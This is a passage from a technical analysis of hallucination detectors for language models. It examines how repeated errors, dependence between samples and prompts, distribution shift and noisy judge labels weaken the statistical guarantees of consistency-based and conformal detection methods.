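| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 100 | 16 | 4.0% | over 99.9% | 42% |

With 20 samples, the detector catches nearly every error that varies between samples. Another 80 samples add nothing, because the detector flags repeated errors only as often as it flags correct answers. If 40% of errors vary and 60% repeat, power at a 5% false alarm rate is at most 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 43%.

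A different statistic would not help either. In this example, repeated errors and correct answers have the same score distribution, so the total variation distance between the samples from hallucinated and correct outputs is at most 0.4, however many samples there are.

This limit is easy to miss in pooled data. In the example, hallucinated outputs have an average disagreement of 30% and correct outputs 10%. If every hallucination had the same 30% chance of disagreement per sample, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee error rates under 5% with 150 samples, but no hallucination in the example has a 30% rate. Theorem 5's exponentially falling bound on misses likewise applies only if all hallucinated scores are independent draws from a single distribution, F₁.

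An operator can check for such a limit by using labelled questions to plot detection power against the number of samples. If the curve levels off well below 100%, the money for more samples would be better spent on a different kind of score.

### Consistency is not correctness

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, studied consistency by changing the prompt instead of drawing new samples. They gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions in several equivalent forms, such as with the options or worked examples reordered. They called an answer consistent if two randomly chosen forms led to the same choice at least 80% of the time.

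One of their medical questions concerns a pregnant woman with fever and joint pain. The correct option was amoxicillin, but Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, in every version of the prompt. Shuffling the options would not have warned a doctor about this error. The base model, Llama3-8B, made the same mistake in the default version but changed its answer when the order changed.

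The researchers then tested four detection scores: perplexity, entropy, a score based on embedding similarity, and a version of SelfCheckGPT. For each model, they compared the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, and of consistent and inconsistent answers. They tested each difference across the 16 models, once for each combination of the three datasets and four scores, which gave 12 tests per comparison. The difference between consistent and inconsistent answers was significant at the 5% level in 11 of the 12 tests, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers in 6.

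On TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, none of the four scores differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers. This is expected, because most of the errors on TruthfulQA were consistent. On the other two datasets, three of the four scores did differ, so the paper's claim that detectors find consistency and not correctness is too strong. The scores track consistency more reliably than correctness, but they also help identify errors where errors tend to be inconsistent.

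The p-values do not measure the size of these differences. Ganesh and colleagues also caution that averaging the scores for each model may hide some of their predictive power. The models date from 2021 to 2024, and several belong to the same families, so they are not 16 independent pieces of evidence.

### When correct answers vary more

Correct answers can also have higher entropy than false ones. Suppose a user asks a model to name a river in France, and it gives eleven answers: the Loire four times, the Seine four times and the Rhône three times. All are correct, but they form three clusters, so the semantic entropy is 1.09 nats, higher than the 0.93 nats for the Suez question when the answers were split between two dates. If the model instead gave 1859 for the canal every time, the entropy would be 0. A detector that flags high entropy would then flag the correct river answers and accept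 the false date.

Neither reversing the detector nor using a two-sided test would solve this, because both would flag answers on which all samples agree, and those answers are usually more likely to be correct. Calibrating separately on open-ended questions would stop the detector from flagging so many correct answers to those questions, but the detector would still miss the repeated falsehood.

Darshan and colleagues found some signs of a reversed shift. Repeated errors had an AUROC below 0.5 in 5 of the 12 settings, including all four models on HotpotQA, so their answers tended to disagree less than those to correct prompts. The lowest value was 0.34, for Dream. Two design choices lower these figures. The researchers selected repeated errors for their agreement, and they counted a prompt as correct if even one of its three answers was right, so some "correct" prompts had two wrong answers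 that disagreed with the right one.

Villani and colleagues' tables give weaker evidence for complete sets of answers. For GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K, embedding regression had an AUROC of 0.456 and SelfCheckGPT 0.475, while CES reached 0.669. The first two values might be below 0.5 because correct solutions to a mathematics problem can differ a lot in their wording and steps, but both are close enough to 0.5 to be chance.

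Other signals detect some repeated errors. Darshan and colleagues trained a classifier on how the diffusion models filled in a single answer, including how early each token became fixed. It had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors, although varying errors were still easier to detect. Confidence alone was not useful for LLaDA, averaging 0.951 for correct answers and 0.950 for wrong ones on TriviaQA.

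Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *UHP Detection*, studied models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. To show that consistency can be misleading, they give examples of a correct answer with high inconsistency and a hallucinated one with high consistency. Their method turns each question into a statement and its negation, such as "There is a cat in the image" and "There is no cat in the image". The model judges both as true or false, first with slightly altered images and then with paraphrased statements. A classifier combines 14 measures of agreement from these four groups of judgements.

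In the best case, the AUROC was 18.7 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier method that uses only model outputs. The classifier needs labelled training examples. The negated statement can reveal a model that accepts both a claim and its opposite, even when its original answer never changes. But if a model consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, all four groups will be consistent with its original answer, and the error will look like a reliable fact.

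## Dependent scores, differences between prompts, and shifts after calibration

Repeated errors and varying errors have such different scores that no single F₁ describes all hallucinated prompts. Scores also differ among correct prompts, so a test that assumes a single F₀ can raise far more false alarms than its bound allows.

### A hundred answers to one prompt

In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) estimate each prompt's probability of a wrong answer from the share of wrong answers among ten samples. They can do this because repeated answers to one prompt are i.i.d. They then train a classifier to predict errors from the model's activations on the prompt, before the model writes anything. On reading-comprehension questions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 for Gemma-4-E2B and 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B.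 The probability of an error therefore varies a lot between prompts, and much of that variation is predictable.

For any one prompt, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average score is likely to stray from that prompt's own mean. The bound may not hold when an operator uses one mean for all prompts. Suppose half of the correct prompts have a mean suspicion score of 0.1 and the other half, whose answers are harder or can be worded in more than one way, have a mean of 0.5. The overall mean is 0.3. A detector flags an output when its average score exceeds 0.45, which is 0.15 above the overall mean. The table compares Hoeffding's bound for the overall mean with the actual false alarm rate when each score is 0 or 1.

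| Answers per prompt | Pooled Hoeffding bound | Actual false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 31% |
| 20 | 41% | 29% |
| 50 | 11% | 38% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 41% |
| 400 | below 0.00001% | 49% |

With 100 answers, the actual rate is 41% if the detector flags only averages above 0.45, and 43% if it also flags an average of exactly 0.45. As the number of answers grows, the averages for the second half of the prompts settle near 0.5, so the detector ends up flagging all of them. The actual rate therefore tends to 50%, while the bound tends to zero.

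Hoeffding's inequality would hold if each of the 100 scores came from a different, randomly chosen prompt. Scores from one prompt share that prompt's mean, so they are not independent draws from the pooled distribution. The prompt means have a variance of 0.04, which sampling more answers to the same prompt can't reduce. The average score of 100 answers to one prompt therefore has about the same variance as the average of five independent scores from the pool, and however many answers are sampled, the equivalent number of independent scores never exceeds 5.25.

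An operator who knew that no correct prompt has a mean above 0.5 could set the threshold at 0.5 + √(ln 20/200) = 0.62. This would keep the false alarm rate under 5% for every correct prompt with 100 answers. But the highest mean among correct prompts is the right endpoint of the distribution of their means, and calibration data can't locate it without further assumptions.

### Ranking whole prompts

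The conformal p-values of Li and colleagues avoid this error because each prompt contributes only one number per scoring method. The answers to a prompt can depend on each other in any way, and prompts can have different means, as long as the prompts are exchangeable. FactTest has the same advantage.

In the example, a large calibration set would contain both kinds of prompt in equal numbers. With a 5% limit and 100 answers per prompt, the threshold would be about 0.56. The detector would then flag almost none of the prompts with a mean of 0.1 and 9.7% of those with a mean of 0.5, or 4.8% overall.

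The limit applies only to the overall false alarm rate, a guarantee statisticians call marginal. If a group contains a fraction π of the correct prompts, an overall limit of α allows a false alarm rate of up to α/π within that group. A group with a 5% share could therefore trigger a false alarm on every correct prompt without breaking a 5% limit. A pharmacist who asks only about drug doses may see a very different rate from the one the operator calibrated.

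Asking the same prompt again may not change the detector's decision. If each score averages many answers, the prompt gets nearly the same score every time. A false alarm rate of 5% then means that, among prompts the model answers correctly, about one in twenty is flagged almost every time and the rest almost never are.

A test that instead limits the false alarm rate for every single prompt must give up its power, unless the operator assumes something about how prompts resemble each other. Correct answers to a prompt outside the calibration set might score exactly as hallucinated answers usually do, and the calibration data can't rule this out. To keep the false alarm rate for such a prompt at or below α, the detector must flag those scores with probability at most α. It then flags hallucinated outputs at most that often too.

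When there are only a few groups, calibrating each one separately can provide a limit for each. With α = δ = 0.05, FactTest needs at least 59 wrong answers to calibrate each group, so ten topics need at least 590.

### Tokens within one answer

CES assumes that the tokens of all correct answers are i.i.d. Villani and colleagues checked this on 18,705 answers by computing the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between the entropy of one token and that of the next. The median autocorrelation was 0.061, and 15.8% of the answers had an autocorrelation above 0.3 in absolute value. In 80.5% of the answers, it fell within ±1.96/√n, the range that should contain about 95% of estimates from n independent tokens.

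A positive correlation ρ reduces the information that tokens carry about the mean. A common approximation multiplies the number of tokens by (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is 0.89 at the median correlation. Villani and colleagues conclude that the loss of power is only about 11%. At ρ = 0.3, the factor is 0.54, so ten tokens carry as much information as 5.4 independent ones.

They also argue, mistakenly, that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test keeps its limit on false alarms despite the dependence because it is distribution-free. "Distribution-free" means that the limit holds for any continuous F₀, provided the draws are independent. If ten tokens carry only as much information as 5.4 independent ones, a threshold set for ten independent tokens will raise too many false alarms.

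For answers of 4–15 tokens, these autocorrelations are very weak evidence individually. The range for independent data is ±0.51 with 15 tokens and ±0.98 with four, but the usual formula can't give an absolute value above 0.81 with four tokens. Any answer with five or fewer tokens falls inside the range, however strongly its tokens depend on each other. The share of 80.5% therefore overstates the evidence for independence.

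The usual formula is also biased downwards. For n independent draws, it averages −1/n, which is −0.25 for four tokens and −0.07 for 15, so a median of 0.061 is higher than independence would produce. Correcting for this bias in a ten-token answer raises the correlation to roughly 0.16 and lowers the factor from 0.89 to 0.72.

A more serious problem is that the autocorrelation misses differences between answers, because the formula first subtracts each answer's average. In the example with means of 0.1 and 0.5, the scores for any one prompt have no autocorrelation, yet the pooled bound still fails. CES would fail in the same way if correct answers to some questions had higher average entropy, which seems likely because some questions allow more freedom of wording than others. A better check would compare the variance of the answers' average entropies with the single-token variance divided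 by the number of tokens. If the first is much larger, the theorem's exponential bound doesn't describe real answers.

Dependence also increases the number of answers that the reference distribution requires. Suppose every correct answer has m tokens. The first tokens of L independent answers are independent of each other, as are the second tokens, and so on. Applying the DKW inequality to each position and adding the failure probabilities gives

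P(sup over x of |F̂₀(x) − F₀(x)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2m exp(−2Lε²),

where F₀ is now the average distribution over the m positions. This holds for any dependence within an answer. For ten-token answers and ε = δ = 0.05, it requires 1,199 correct answers, compared with 74 if all tokens are independent.

### Forty-five pairs from ten answers

Some consistency scores compare every sampled answer with every other one. Ten answers give 45 pairwise entailment scores, which are not independent observations because each answer is used in nine of them.

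Suppose a model answers the Suez question ten times, always with either 1859 or 1869, and each pair of answers scores 1 if the dates match and 0 otherwise. The split between the two dates determines how many of the 45 pairs match. A five-five split gives 20 matches, a six-four split gives 21, and the other possible totals are 24, 29, 36 and 45. If the model gives one date 80% of the time, the average of the 45 scores has the same variance as an average of 8.6 independent scores.

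Hoeffding's 1963 paper has a bound for such averages, which belong to a class called U-statistics. Let U be the average score over all pairs of m i.i.d. answers, θ its expected value and R the range of the scores. Then

P(U − θ ≥ Δ) ≤ exp(−2⌊m/2⌋Δ²/R²),

where ⌊m/2⌋ is m/2 rounded down. To see why, put the answers in any order and pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. These ⌊m/2⌋ pairs have no answer in common, so their scores are independent. U is the mean of such averages over all possible orders. Because the exponential function is convex, the expected value of exp(λ(U − θ)) is no larger than for a single order, and the rest of the proof is the same as for independent scores.

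For ten answers and a gap of 0.2 on a 0–1 scale, the bound on the false alarm rate is exp(−0.4), or 67%. Treating the pairs as independent would give 2.7%, so ten answers would appear to be enough for a 5% false alarm rate. Hoeffding's bound requires 76 answers to reach 5%, and these form 2,850 pairs. Running the language-inference model in both directions doubles the number of scores but adds no answers, so the bound stays the same.

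Comparing each further answer only with the main one gives ten scores instead of 45, but those ten are i.i.d. given the main answer. Differences between prompts remain a problem for both versions, because θ is the expected value for a single prompt.

### When users ask different questions

Even a test with one score per prompt depends on new prompts resembling the calibration prompts. If no kind of correct prompt becomes more than ρ times as common as it was in calibration, the false alarm rate is at most ρ times its old value. In the earlier example, if a user asks only the second kind of question, its share doubles from 50% to 100%, and the false alarm rate doubles from 4.8% to 9.7%.

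The same bound applies to coverage, the share of cases in which a conformal set of possible answers contains the right one. *COFT* (2026), which presents a method for reducing bias in a model's reasoning, measured coverage for LLaMA-2-13B against a 90% target.

| Prompts | Estimated maximum density ratio | Lowest coverage the bound allows | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 1.0 | 90% | 91% |
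| Different style | 1.3 | 87% | 88% |
| Different topics | 1.4 | 86% | 87% |

These shifts were mild. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) studied answers based on retrieved documents. The guarantee frequently failed on all three datasets when the calibration data came from a different distribution and Llama-3.2-3B was the scoring model. Entailment-based scores had seemed robust when Qwen3-4B computed them, but they got worse with the Llama model. An operator therefore can't assume that a score will stay robust when a different model computes it.

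### When the system itself changes

A threshold can fail even if users keep asking the same questions. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models with a coverage target of 90%. Average coverage was 90.2% when calibration and deployment used the same inference configuration, but it fell substantially when the configurations differed, even with the same tasks and trained models.

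The instructions in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calibrated an abstention threshold on a default prompt template with a 10% limit on risk. The measured risk was 7.8% with a more formal template, but 20.3% with one that told the model to reason first. Recalibrating on answers from the reasoning template reduced the risk to 6.7%, and a few hundred labelled examples were enough.

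The paper attributes the failure to the higher entropy of reasoning outputs, but this explanation seems incomplete. If the system answers only when its uncertainty score is low, generally higher scores should make it answer fewer questions, which would normally lower the risk. The new template probably also changed how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, or how often the model was wrong.

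Temperature directly affects how often samples agree. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.9 and gives one wrong date with probability 0.1, depending on a single token. A detector draws 20 further answers at temperature 1 and flags the main answer if at least five disagree with it. Its false alarm rate is 4.3%. At temperature 1.3, the probability of the wrong date rises to 0.16 and the false alarm rate to 19%. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduces the false alarm rate to about 0.1%, but many errors that used to vary between samples would then repeat, and the detector would miss them.

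A new model version can simultaneously change the answers, the scores and the share of errors that repeat. Villani and colleagues describe CES as comparable across models and tasks without a new threshold. Their AUROCs can't confirm this claim. Testing it would require fixing a threshold on one model and measuring false alarms on another.

### Covariate shift and a changed score

Nie and colleagues correct FactTest for covariate shift by reweighting the calibration answers. Under covariate shift, the probability that a given answer to a given question is correct stays the same, but the probability that an answer with a given score is correct may change.

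For example, suppose that among answers with a certainty score of 0.9, 90% of trivia answers and 60% of drug-dose answers are correct. If the mix at that score changes from nine trivia answers per drug-dose answer to equal numbers of each, the share of correct answers falls from 87% to 75%. This is a covariate shift, which reweighting can correct, but an operator who looked only at scores might conclude that the score had stopped working.

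Reweighting doesn't help when the same text gets a different score, as after a switch to another entailment model, or when the correct answer changes, as after an election. The kind of change determines how much of the old calibration set the operator can still use.

| What changed | What the operator can keep | What calibration needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of questions | Old answers, scores and labels | Density ratios, or labelled answers to the new mix |
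| Entailment model | Old answers and labels | New scores for the stored answers |
| Temperature of the further samples only | Main answers and their labels | New samples and new scores |
| Model version or prompt template | Questions and reference answers | New answers, scores and labels |
| The facts themselves | Questions and stored answers | New labels |

An operator who replaces the entailment model can therefore rescore the stored calibration answers without paying for new labels. The third row applies to methods that label a single main answer. Li and colleagues label a prompt by its sampled answers, so they would need new labels after a change of temperature too.

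### A contaminated reference distribution

The labels can be wrong from the start. The unsupervised version of CES ignores them and pools all answers. If the pooled distribution is within γ of F₀, and the estimate is within ε of the pooled distribution, then the estimate is within ε + γ of F₀ by the triangle inequality.

When hallucinated tokens make up a share γ of the pool, the shift is exactly γ times the distance between F₀ and F₁. If the answers have similar lengths, the median hallucination rate of 27% and the median distance of 0.10 give a shift of about 0.027. The shift is small because F₀ and F₁ are so close, which also makes detection weak.

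An operator who doesn't know the distance between F₀ and F₁ has to allow for the full γ. For a CES threshold of 0.90, an estimation error of 0.05 and γ = 0.27, the bound on false alarms is then the bound for a threshold of 0.70, rather than the threshold of 0.87 found earlier without contamination.

### Half the labels flipped

Villani and colleagues also flipped between 0.1% and 50% of the calibration labels at random and left the test labels unchanged. Over 30 repetitions in each of the 80 settings, the median AUROC was 0.6530 with half the labels flipped and 0.6531 with the original labels. They conclude that an operator can use noisy labels "without any performance penalty".

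We can learn little about labels from this result, because the ranking barely depends on them. A detector that used only F̂₀(h̄) would rank answers by average entropy for any strictly increasing F̂₀. CES multiplies two such factors, so changing F̂₀ can alter the ranking slightly. When half the labels are flipped at random, the reference distribution comes from a random mixture of correct and hallucinated answers. The same is true of the unsupervised version, which had the same AUROC.

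Suppose 27% of outputs are hallucinated, and the scores of correct and hallucinated outputs are normally distributed with equal variances and an AUROC of 0.653. The operator sets the threshold so that 5% of the outputs labelled correct score above it.

| Calibration labels | AUROC | Actual false alarm rate | Detection power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 0.653 | 5.0% | 14% |
| Half flipped at random | 0.653 | 3.2% | 10% |

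The AUROC is the same in both rows, but flipping the labels reduces the detector's already low power by more than a quarter. The false alarm rate stays under its limit here only because the mislabelled outputs tend to have higher scores, which raises the threshold.

### Random and systematic mistakes by the judge

Random labelling mistakes also make FactTest stricter. Suppose 30% of answers are wrong and the judge flips 10% of all labels. About 21% of the calibration answers labelled wrong are then actually correct, and they raise the threshold because correct answers tend to have high certainty scores. With the minimum of 59 answers labelled wrong, the threshold is the highest score among them, so a single mislabelled answer can make the system refuse nearly everything.

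Experiments with related methods found the same pattern. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims in image descriptions, flipped 15% of its calibration labels at random. With a risk limit of 10%, the measured risk fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, and abstention rose from 25% to 77%. *SCOPE* (2026), which decides when to trust a language model's comparison of two responses, also stayed within its 10% limit at every noise level. With 20% of labels flipped, it accepted almost no comparisons in many settings, as expected, since even perfect comparisons would then look wrong 20% of the time.

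Real judges don't make mistakes at random, and *IntroConformal* acknowledges that systematic errors could make the threshold too permissive. A judge that makes the same errors as the model will accept the false answers that the model repeats with confidence. Suppose the judge marks 10% of wrong answers as correct, and these have the highest certainty scores. They are then missing from FactTest's calibration set, so a threshold that accepts 5% of the remaining wrong answers accepts 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5% of all wrong answers, although an evaluation with the same judge would show 5%.

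For conformal p-values that limit false alarms, the dangerous mistake is for the judge to wrongly reject correct prompts with high suspicion scores. The calibration set then looks too uniform, and similar prompts in use will trigger false alarms. In the worst case, wrongly rejecting 10% of correct prompts raises the actual false alarm rate to 19% when the limit is 10%.

The ROUGE-L labels of Li and colleagues carry this risk. Correct answers in varied wording may overlap too little with the reference to be labeled correct, and they also overlap little with each other. The lexical similarity score also uses ROUGE-L to compare the answers with each other, so the label and the score can be wrong about the same prompts.

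If label errors are random and their rate is known, an operator can correct for them. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) points out that ordinary conformal calibration on noisy labels does not give the right coverage for the true labels. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the right threshold when a known share of labels has been replaced by random ones.

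A similar calculation works for hallucination labels. Let g be the share of hallucinated outputs among those labelled correct, and h the share of correct outputs among those labelled hallucinated. If A(t) and B(t) are the shares that score above t in the two labelled groups, the actual false alarm rate is

((1 − h)A(t) − gB(t)) / (1 − g − h).

This requires true labels for a sample of outputs to estimate g and h, and it assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the score. If half the labels are flipped at random, g + h = 1 and the denominator is zero. The two labelled groups then contain the same mix of hallucinated and correct outputs, so the false alarm rate can't be recovered from them, however large they are, even though the AUROC is still 0.653.
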